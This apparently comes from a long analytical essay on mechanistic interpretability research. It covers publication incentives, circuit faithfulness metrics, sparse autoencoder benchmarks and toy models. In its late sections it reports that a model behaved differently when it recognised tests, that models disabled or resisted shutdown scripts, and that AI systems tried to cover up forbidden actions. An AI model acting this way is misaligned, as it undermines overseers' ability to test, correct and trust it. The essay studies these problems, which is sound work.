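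Other surveys don't sort papers into new methods and case studies. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) arranges papers by research question, and notes that three comparable surveys arrange them by technique. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) recorded the technique, the type and size of model and whether code was available, but not the kind of contribution. The papers are also hard to collect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned mostly medical research, while the Web of Science database returned only 24 papers.

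No existing count settles the question, because they all cover published or cited work and none compares it with what conferences rejected. If method papers made up 77% of submissions as well as 77% of accepted papers, reviewers showed no preference. If they made up 60% of submissions, and a quarter of all submissions were accepted, the acceptance rate was 32% for method papers and 14% for the rest. ICLR keeps its rejected submissions online with their reviews, so someone could do this count for at least one major conference.

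### Does publication pressure fit the record?

Reviewers were clearly willing to accept case studies. ICLR accepted the paper on the name-task circuit and Nanda's study of modular addition in the same year, and NeurIPS accepted the paper on the hand-built Greater-Than circuit a few months later. Leading conferences have accepted such work since. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, for example, studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tracks what the characters in a short story believe. They found that the model marks characters and objects by their order in the story, then uses those marks to look back and retrieve the answer when asked a question.

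A few accepted case studies can't show how likely such papers were to be accepted, because rejected ones are harder to find. The accepted papers also offered reviewers more than a case study. Wang and colleagues list three contributions: the circuit, lessons about techniques, and criteria for judging whether a circuit is faithful, complete and free of unnecessary parts. Nanda's paper offered the "progress measures" of its title. Perhaps any good case study produces tools along the way, but authors would also add such contributions if they expected reviewers to ask what was new. This overlap also makes paper counts less reliable, since a reader could reasonably classify Wang and colleagues' paper as either a case study or a methods paper.

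Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) blame incentives in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They write that conferences can accept papers "based purely on methodological novelty" and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering, but they do not count how often either happens. They also want more applications, not more case studies, and they describe early circuit studies as exploratory work that the field needs. If they are right, rewarding novelty discourages useful work, but a detailed account of one behaviour in one small model might do no better under the rules they propose.

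The origins of the two series are evidence against publication pressure as the main cause. Google DeepMind and OpenAI built three of the four SAE variants after Anthropic had shown that the approach could work, and the fourth started as forum posts. This looks more like researchers, led by a few large laboratories, following up a striking result. It doesn't rule out publication pressure, because company researchers publish too. The gated SAE appeared at NeurIPS and TopK at ICLR, and a good publication record helps people in industry change jobs.

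Arthur Conmy's career offers a small comparison between settings, because he moved from a case study to methods without a university post. He worked on the name-task circuit at Redwood Research, then led the work on ACDC, which he began partly at Redwood and published as an independent researcher. He then helped write the paper on edge attribution patching and joined Google DeepMind, where he worked on the gated SAE. He had seen how laborious it was to find a circuit by hand, which is reason enough to want an algorithm. But he is only one person, and an independent researcher may need publications as badly as any student.

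His path fits the argument that a young field needs tools before it can do many case studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a version of this argument, in which methods come first and understanding later, as in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had clear measures of success, so researchers abandoned bad methods, whereas in explainability nobody can tell whether a new method is an improvement. This objection is fair for the more marginal SAE variants but weaker for ACDC, whose results could be compared with known, though imperfect, circuits.

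If people build tools for the sake of case studies, case studies should eventually use them, but the record is mixed. Anthropic used a descendant of the SAE for a set of case studies in 2025. Prakash and colleagues relied mainly on patching experiments that they designed for the purpose. The three sections labelled "case study" in the survey by Barez and colleagues are all about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences of text and were described by Anthropic researchers in 2021 and 2022. Induction heads may only be a convenient running example, but they are an old one for a survey published in November 2026.

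Researchers may also prefer general results for their own sake. Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 people in NLP what was missing from interpretability research. A quarter of those who answered the question mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding, and one wanted less attention to "interesting individual behaviors". Someone with this preference would mark down case studies as a reviewer and avoid writing them as an author, even if promotion didn't depend on it.

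Publication pressure explains the later SAE papers better than the early ones. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. University groups kept proposing variants for the rest of that year, including one that pushes features to differ from each other and one that exploits word order. One would expect this if new variants were still a dependable way to get a paper. But Anthropic was also still investing in related methods, and some academics may simply have thought that Google DeepMind had given up too early.

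## Did benchmarks improve methods or turn effort toward scores?

In most of machine learning, people stop using a bad method after it scores poorly on a shared test. Interpretability researchers had few shared tests before 2025, and a team that proposed a method usually also chose how to score it. Between January and April of that year, three groups published benchmarks that scored competing methods on the same scale. Researchers already had one widely used score, the faithfulness of a circuit, but they calculated it in so many ways that they could rarely compare their results.

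### What a faithfulness score measures

The usual formula compares three versions of a model. Researchers first run the full model $N$. They then *ablate* everything outside the proposed circuit $C$, which means overwriting those activations so that they no longer carry information about the particular text. Finally they ablate everything, which leaves an empty circuit $\varnothing$. If $m$ is the score on the task, such as the margin for Mary over John, faithfulness is

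$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the margin is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then $2.8/3.5$, or 80%. If the researchers instead overwrite activations with values from a different set of sentences, the margins might fall to 2.0 for the circuit and −1.0 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness would then be $3.0/5.0$, or 60%, even though neither the model nor the circuit has changed.

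The score can also exceed 100%. If a circuit leaves out the heads that lower the margin for the right answer, its margin under the first method might be 4.7, which gives $4.2/3.5$, or 120%. Such a circuit describes the model poorly because it does the task better than the model does.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six such choices and examined how much they matter for real circuits. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to overwrite whole components or only the connections between them, what values to put in their place, and at which words to do so. They must also decide whether to destroy information in a run on the original text or restore it in a run on the altered text, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Miller and his coauthors compared seven published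 studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had scored it at 87% using a simpler ratio, the circuit's margin divided by the model's, which leaves out the empty circuit. Depending on the combination of choices, the new scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but tested it by overwriting whole heads. Miller and colleagues got a median score well over 100% when they instead overwrote connections at those words, the test that most closely matches the original claim.

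The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all sentences and then took the ratio, but taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives much higher scores. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the ratio becomes very large when the full model's margin between the two names is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual sentences.

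A model whose circuit is known in advance might settle the matter. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers can look up the algorithm the model runs. Conmy and colleagues used two such models to test ACDC, their automatic circuit search. One of the models outputs, at each point in a text, the proportion of characters so far that were the letter x.

In this model, one connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Overwriting it with values from another text changes nothing, so a circuit can omit it, but overwriting it with zeros destroys the positions and breaks the model, so the circuit must include it. Conmy and colleagues had used zeros to define the "true" circuit but values from other texts to search for it, so their scoring penalized the search for correctly omitting this connection. Miller and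 colleagues used one method for both and adapted two rival algorithms to work on connections. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

An author who needed a high score could exploit this freedom, but nobody has shown that Wang and colleagues did, and their order of averaging gave lower scores than the alternative. The more common problem is probably that readers can't compare the faithfulness percentages reported in different papers.

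### One set of rules for circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), dealt with this problem by fixing most of the choices. Its circuit track has four tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. It tests GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can do. Every text comes with a fixed altered version, which supplies the values for overwriting.

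A method must also produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. The main score is the average distance between their faithfulness and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, and a CMD of zero is perfect. A second score, CPR, is the area under $f$ itself, so a circuit scores higher for doing the task well, even if it outperforms the model. Mueller and colleagues separated the two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both.

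The common scale made some differences between methods clear. On the name task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Edge attribution patching, the fast approximation that Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced, scored 0.03, while patching every connection exactly, which is far slower, scored 0.02. A method that links components whose vectors look similar, without intervening on the model, scored 0.42. In Llama, that method did worse than random circuits, at 0.83 against 0.74.

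Fixed rules still favour some methods. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used the altered texts but 0.29 when it used average activations (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses the altered texts. A researcher who finds a circuit for a slightly different question will score badly without having made a mistake.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition used this benchmark, and Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. There was little left to gain on the name task, where the best entries in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.02, the same as exact patching, and the best entry in Qwen matched the existing record of 0.01.

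CPR left more room for improvement. One team raised it on the GPT-2 name task from 2.30 to 2.43 by averaging the importance scores from four methods. A CPR above 2 means that the circuits' faithfulness, averaged over all sizes, is more than twice the full model's score of 1. Pushing CPR higher can help to find the parts that favour the right answer, but the resulting circuits describe what the model does less accurately. If reviewers treated CPR as the measure of a good explanation, authors would have a reason to leave out the parts that work against the answer. Mueller and colleagues reduced that risk by publishing CMD alongside CPR.

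### Did better reconstruction make better sparse autoencoders?

Before 2025, the closest thing to a benchmark for sparse autoencoders was the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Researchers could measure this without labelled data, and most papers on new designs used it as their main result.

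*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could do well on both reconstruction and sparsity without researchers learning anything from it. An SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature, and it would then reconstruct each one perfectly with only one feature active at a time.

Their benchmark therefore adds other tests, for a total of eight metrics. In *sparse probing*, a classifier must recognise a concept from a handful of SAE features. The *absorption* test measures the gaps in general features that the Matryoshka SAE was designed to close. *RAVEL* checks whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French. Another test removes dangerous biological knowledge and checks whether other knowledge remains.

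Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, reconstructed Gemma's activations best. The Matryoshka design was somewhat worse at reconstruction, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight metrics. As the number of features grew, most designs became worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka generally improved. Newer designs beat the original on five metrics, so years of fixes had brought some improvement, but better reconstruction was not a reliable sign of which fixes were useful.

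There are two reasons to be cautious about the Matryoshka design's win. Karvonen and Neel Nanda also helped write the Matryoshka paper, so people with a stake in the design helped choose the tests. The design's advantage on one of the tests for separating concepts also did not appear in Pythia, a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think Pythia may not represent the relevant concepts well enough.

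David Chanin, another of the benchmark's creators, later checked its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), and two of them failed badly. In one, *spurious correlation removal*, researchers start with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They delete the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In the other, *targeted probe perturbation*, they delete the features tied to one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work.

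When Chanin deleted 500 features, an SAE's scores on both tests fell during training, as though training made it worse. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and constructed a perfect SAE for the 4,096 most common ones. On the spurious correlation test at its standard setting, this perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The two tests account for two of Matryoshka's five wins.

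The other tests worked better, but mostly for detecting large differences. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested sets, using three random starts for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine measures, a different version scored best for each of the three random starts.

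This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes a small variation. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as three rivals, and a researcher compares them on five noisy metrics. The new version has a 25% chance of coming first on any one metric. If the metrics are independent, its chance of coming first on at least one is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. Independence is a reasonable assumption because Chanin found almost no agreement between the metrics' rankings of similar SAEs (a correlation of 0.08). A literature can therefore fill with false improvements without anyone cheating, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories.

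More data can reduce the noise. The most reliable test that Chanin examined was a newer form of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Two runs on the same SAE differed so little that a gap of 0.008 between two SAEs was meaningful. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, the gap had to be at least 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

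A benchmark that compares SAEs only with one another cannot show whether anyone should use them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and much simpler ways of finding a direction in the activations. It used 500 concepts from automatically labelled SAE features and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and *steer* the model, which means making the model include the concept in its answers.

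The simplest method, difference of means, needs some texts that contain the concept and some that don't. For each group, it averages the activations $h$, and the direction is

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

A researcher detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along $w$, and steers the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations while it generates text. The methods that learned from examples used 144 per concept, partly written by another language model.

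A language model also gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall grade is their harmonic mean, so an answer that mentions the concept constantly but makes no sense gets zero. The table gives averages over all four layers.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
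| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Like many case studies, Wu and colleagues' benchmark paper also introduced a new method. The method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both jobs and did better at steering than any other method that edits activations.

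When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the failure came from misleading automatic labels. They acknowledge this, and say that these labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that counted words also scored almost exactly 0.917, so this task hardly required looking inside the model.

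Choosing features better didn't help with steering in that experiment, but later researchers looked for features in other ways. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most features either respond to a concept in the input or influence the output, and that few do both. Selecting features by their effect on the output let SAEs outscore the other activation-based methods in one layer and reach 90.7% of the best score in another.

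Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Their features steered Gemma-2-9B nearly as well as LoRA finetuning, but not as well as prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, so they tested only concepts for which they had already found a promising feature. That is an easier test than 500 concepts sampled from a list.

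Other researchers improved steering without SAEs. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates what a prompt does to a model's activations. The method beat prompting on two of the benchmark's four combinations of model and layer, which no activation-based method had done in the original comparison. Here the benchmark seems to have worked as its creators hoped. After simple methods outperformed a popular one, researchers found out why it had failed or built something better.

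Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features differently in the second track of MIB, by looking for the parts of an activation that hold one step of a calculation. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, because 7 plus 5 is 12, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If some features of the model's activations store whether a one is carried, copying those features from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

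The researchers trained a mask to select the best SAE features for each task, and did the same with neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation. SAE features usually did worse. In Gemma-2, averaged over layers, they scored 51% on the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, compared with 63% for neurons. On the country of a city, they scored 49%, compared with 53% for neurons. When the researchers used the best layer for each method, SAE features were a point ahead in a few cases and well behind in others. Distributed alignment search, which uses the right answers to learn new directions, did best overall, with 77% and 57% on the same two tests. No method clearly found a representation of the carried 1 when adding numbers, and the models may not use one.

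In the BlackboxNLP competition, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search and raised the score for locating the "country of a city" variable in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues point out that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't contain. The higher score may reflect a better account of Llama or just a more powerful search, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. Researchers had faced the same problem years earlier with probes that were too powerful.

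Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that all these tests use concepts already named. Difference of means needs examples of a concept, while an SAE might find one nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues accept that their best methods require the concepts in advance, and Karvonen and colleagues say that labelled tests cover only a small part of what an SAE learns. The benchmark results are strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect or control a known concept when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about using them to discover new concepts.

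### Is there a right answer to score against?

The main argument against interpretability benchmarks is that they don't measure how well people understand a network. In image classification, a model that scores higher is better at the task, so researchers can try things quickly, with weak statistics, and rely on the score to eliminate what doesn't work. An interpretability method can produce neat clusters and convincing explanations and still be wrong. When neuroscientists applied their standard tools to a 6502 microprocessor, whose workings engineers know completely, they obtained plausible results that missed how the chip processes information. On this view, researchers who bring the habit of chasing scores to interpretability no longer have a score that reliably eliminates bad methods.

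Researchers can also test methods on networks with planted mechanisms, where the right answer is known. Tracr compiles a program into a network. InterpBench trains a network to carry out a chosen circuit, so its weights come from training, as they do in an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind for the name task and checked whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. The best version of attribution patching scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the random circuits (0.44), even though it had the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small. The planted circuit gave Mueller and colleagues more reason to doubt exact patching, and they suspect that they gave it too few examples because it runs so slowly.

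Researchers plant mechanisms because they can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may no longer resemble the networks they care about. For example, when Chanin changed how he generated artificial activations, within reasonable limits, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal test and the true quality of an SAE swung from 0.90 to −0.10, so a single artificial model could have made the test look excellent or useless.

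Planted mechanisms are therefore better for finding faults in tests and methods than for showing that they work. A test that ranks a perfect SAE below trained ones is flawed, regardless of its results on real language models, but a method that recovers a planted circuit may still fail on a natural one.

The benchmark creators took some of these worries seriously. Mueller and colleagues keep part of their test data private, and they included two little-studied tasks because they feared that methods would become specialised to the familiar ones. Karvonen and colleagues refused to combine their metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. This makes it harder to optimise for a single number, but it also gives authors eight metrics in which to look for a favourable result. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a common five-dimension framework for judging interpretability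 claims, but they still list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Small gains or failed methods?

The benchmarks of 2025 did more to expose weak methods than to reward small gains. Their clearest results were large gaps, such as 0.942 against 0.695 for detecting concepts and 0.03 against 0.42 for finding circuits. Different tests also gave similar results for SAEs. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods did better than SAEs at detecting and steering, and Mueller and colleagues found that SAEs had no general advantage over neurons. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view from its own practical tests in March 2025, which makes it less likely that the academic results came from one badly designed benchmark.

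The criticism that researchers chased scores applies much better to the earlier measure of sparsity and reconstruction. For about two years, authors used it as their main evidence for new SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues then found that it didn't reliably predict performance on other tasks. Publication pressure may have strengthened authors' reliance on it, since it gave them a clear number to improve. But company researchers used it too, and it suited anyone who needed a quick answer and had no labels.

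There is less sign that researchers are rushing to compete on the new leaderboards. Only one team entered the track for features in the BlackboxNLP competition, although an easy route to publication should have attracted more. Low turnout may also reflect the cost of running the methods or the novelty of the benchmark. Comparisons between similar SAEs pose a greater risk, because Chanin found that the winner is often due to chance. If reviewers accept those wins as progress, they will reward variants that are no better than their rivals.

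Academic publishing also deserves some credit for the tests. ICML accepted both SAEBench and MIB in 2025, so its reviewers rewarded work that made popular methods look worse. Most of MIB's authors worked at universities. SAEBench came out of the MATS mentoring programme, and many of its authors were independent. Both groups wanted better ways to compare methods, whether or not they needed papers for an academic career.

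## Why did so much work use small models and simple tasks instead of safety problems?

Many of the people who built mechanistic interpretability joined the field because they feared that AI would cause a catastrophe, but its best-known results are about names in short sentences, the dates of wars and the documentation of Python functions. The benchmarks of 2025 used similar tasks. None of the four tasks in MIB's circuit track is a safety problem, and only one of SAEBench's eight metrics, on dangerous biological knowledge, clearly concerns safety. Academic publishing may have encouraged this, because a small, tidy task helps an author get a clean result before a deadline, but researchers had settled on such tasks before they began submitting to conferences in earnest.

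### Complaints from within AI safety

In February 2023, a critic from within AI safety complained that researchers in this field picked their most attractive examples, studied toy tasks without explaining the choice, relied on so much human effort that the work couldn't scale, and produced very little that an engineer could use. The criticized papers covered curve detectors in an image model, induction heads, the name task and modular addition. Most came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and several never went through a conference. The papers on the name task and modular addition were about to appear at ICLR, but Nanda had decided to publish the modular addition work only after he had done it.

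The complaint about cherry-picking applied partly to *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented a few circuits without accounting for the many others they could have picked. One of these circuits seemed to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons. The group took this as an example of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination. It was also the only such circuit the group showed, and the only one he ever saw. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and superposition may still occur in other networks. But one unrepresentative example helped convince the field that superposition occurs. That idea later justified much work on sparse autoencoders, which are meant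 to separate the mixed features.

Choosing tasks without explanation can mislead readers in the same way. If researchers try several tasks and write up the one with the neatest circuit, readers will think circuits are usually neater than they are. Nobody has shown this happened, but the papers said too little about task selection to rule it out.

The name task shows how studying simple texts can hide gaps in an explanation. Wang and colleagues described a rule that drops any name that occurs twice and gives the one that is left. The rule fails on a text in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and which ends with Bob giving "a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule drops them and gives Alice. The right answer is Charlie, which GPT-2 small gives.

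The model therefore predicts the recipient in some way that the published rule doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit only on sentences built from templates, so the example doesn't refute their result, but it does mean they explained a narrower behaviour than the name "indirect object identification" suggests. One correct completion can't show how the model made the prediction. The model may associate Charlie with the roller skates, for instance, and a patching experiment on similar sentences could test whether the same heads are involved.

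Finding a part of a network that can do a task is also easier than it sounds. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting the right weights from a network can make the remainder perform a task, with no other training. A search for circuits also deletes whatever doesn't help with the task, so it could produce a part that performs the task even though the full model doesn't use that part to do it.

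Simple tasks are also easier to study because researchers can guess the mechanism in advance. They can work out how a program might pick out the leftover name, then look for those steps in the model. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program by hand, and the mechanisms behind an advanced system's dangerous failures will probably be harder to guess. ACDC and its successors sped up the search for a circuit's parts, but people still had to guess the mechanism. The critic wanted researchers to automate that step and to try their tools on practical jobs, such as debugging models or working with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The critic thought exploratory work on toy models should continue but not take up most of the field's effort.

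### Modular addition, a toy model that researchers understand

Even this critic thought the study of modular addition left little doubt about how its network worked. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$, such as 113.

The network learned to treat numbers as rotations, like the hours on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2, the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12.

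The network doesn't handle the angles directly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For a few frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, the network converts each input $a$ and $b$ into a cosine and a sine. Its attention and MLP layers then combine them using a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

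A matching formula gives $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the wrong answers next to the right one would score almost as well. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.998. If the network adds a second frequency with $k = 50$, the right answer scores 2 and the off-by-one answer scores only 0.06. These networks used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

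Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations. They removed chosen frequencies to confirm that the network relied on the ones in their explanation. Researchers can also test an explanation of a toy model like this one on every possible input, because 113 numbers form only 12,769 pairs. They can't do this for a language model such as GPT-2 small, whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

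Nanda and colleagues also chose this task because small networks trained on it show *grokking*, meaning that they memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to get new sums right. Since Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the rotation algorithm while still relying on memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. It began to get new sums right only during this last stage. If larger models acquire abilities in this way, researchers might be able to see a dangerous one developing before it shows in the model's behaviour. Nobody could have tried to track an ability this way without a nearly complete explanation of some network.

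However, the explanation doesn't cover every network that learns this task. Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 that different training settings could produce a different algorithm. In networks without ordinary attention, they found one that they called the "pizza". Instead of adding the two angles, it averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

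The direction of this midpoint from the centre depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and carries no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. The 2025 paper on a universal algorithm argues that such solutions share one abstract form. Even so, if small changes in training can alter how a tiny network adds two numbers, a circuit in GPT-2 small is weak evidence about how other language models handle names.

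Toy models can also expose mistakes in the tools. When researchers applied the same Fourier analysis to networks that had learned modular multiplication, they saw a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a much less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using the wrong transform. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. With $p = 7$, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. The number 2 corresponds to $3^2$ and 4 to $3^4$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1, just as 8 does. When the numbers are labeled by their exponents, the analysis again finds a few clear frequencies. A researcher who made the same mistake with a large language model might never find out, because there would be no known algorithm to check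 against.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026, more than three years after the original result. By then, researchers had studied addition with more than two inputs, polynomials, and a diffusion model that does addition with images and turned out to use the same trigonometry. Some of them had scientific reasons to stay with simple cases. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) argues that a thorough theory of a simple set-up is a good starting point, since even this task is hard to explain fully in larger models. But a solved problem also gives the next author a method and a result to compare with. Publication rewards therefore explain these follow-up studies more easily than they explain the original one.

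### The cost of larger models

At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small's weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied take up 140 gigabytes. A patching experiment needs additional memory for the activations it saves. Each experiment also takes longer on the larger model, so a researcher can test fewer ideas in a week.

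More funding can't solve the problem of access, because activation patching requires a model's weights and companies keep the weights of their best models private. Even researchers at AI companies can't study other companies' private models this way. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team learned that some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted being shut down, it couldn't examine the models' internals to find out why.

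These limits explain the choice of small models better than the choice of simple tasks. A student who could afford only GPT-2 small could still have studied social bias or a planted backdoor in it, instead of how it predicts a sentence's indirect object. Such work would have been messier, and a small model's bias may have little in common with a large model's deception.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

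Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) explains why the company's team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team was disappointed with progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on important behaviours in large models, especially when a model reasoned at length or acted over many steps.

The team now starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task it can study on a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the real goal. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new technique only if those fail.

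Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's safety tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team applied difference of means to a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the resulting direction during the safety tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. However, if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have directly caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind's team thinks this unlikely but recommends checking for it.

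Researchers can sometimes explain a safety problem without looking inside the model. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied. A researcher who needed to publish a mechanistic interpretability paper would have had little reason to stop at this explanation.

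The team no longer regards toy models or GPT-2 small as good default choices for exploratory work, because they are so different from current models that a researcher can easily end up studying a quirk. It still accepts such projects but expects a more convincing argument for how they will help with safety.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI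 reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Neither team depended on conference acceptances as a doctoral student does, yet both spent years on reverse-engineering before changing course. If academic publishing had been the main obstacle to safety research, these teams would probably have turned to safety much earlier. Their delay is easier to explain by their belief that fully understanding networks would eventually help with safety, and by the behaviour of older models. Nanda said in December 2025 that nobody could have studied a model's awareness of being tested in this way even a year before.

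The comparison has limits because company researchers also publish at conferences, and many trained at universities. The lack of suitable models also only partly excuses the focus on simple tasks. Researchers could already have studied refusals, social bias and backdoors in early 2023, when the critic of toy tasks was asking for work on backdoors. The laboratories could have prioritized these problems but mostly chose not to.

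### Safety targets in academic research

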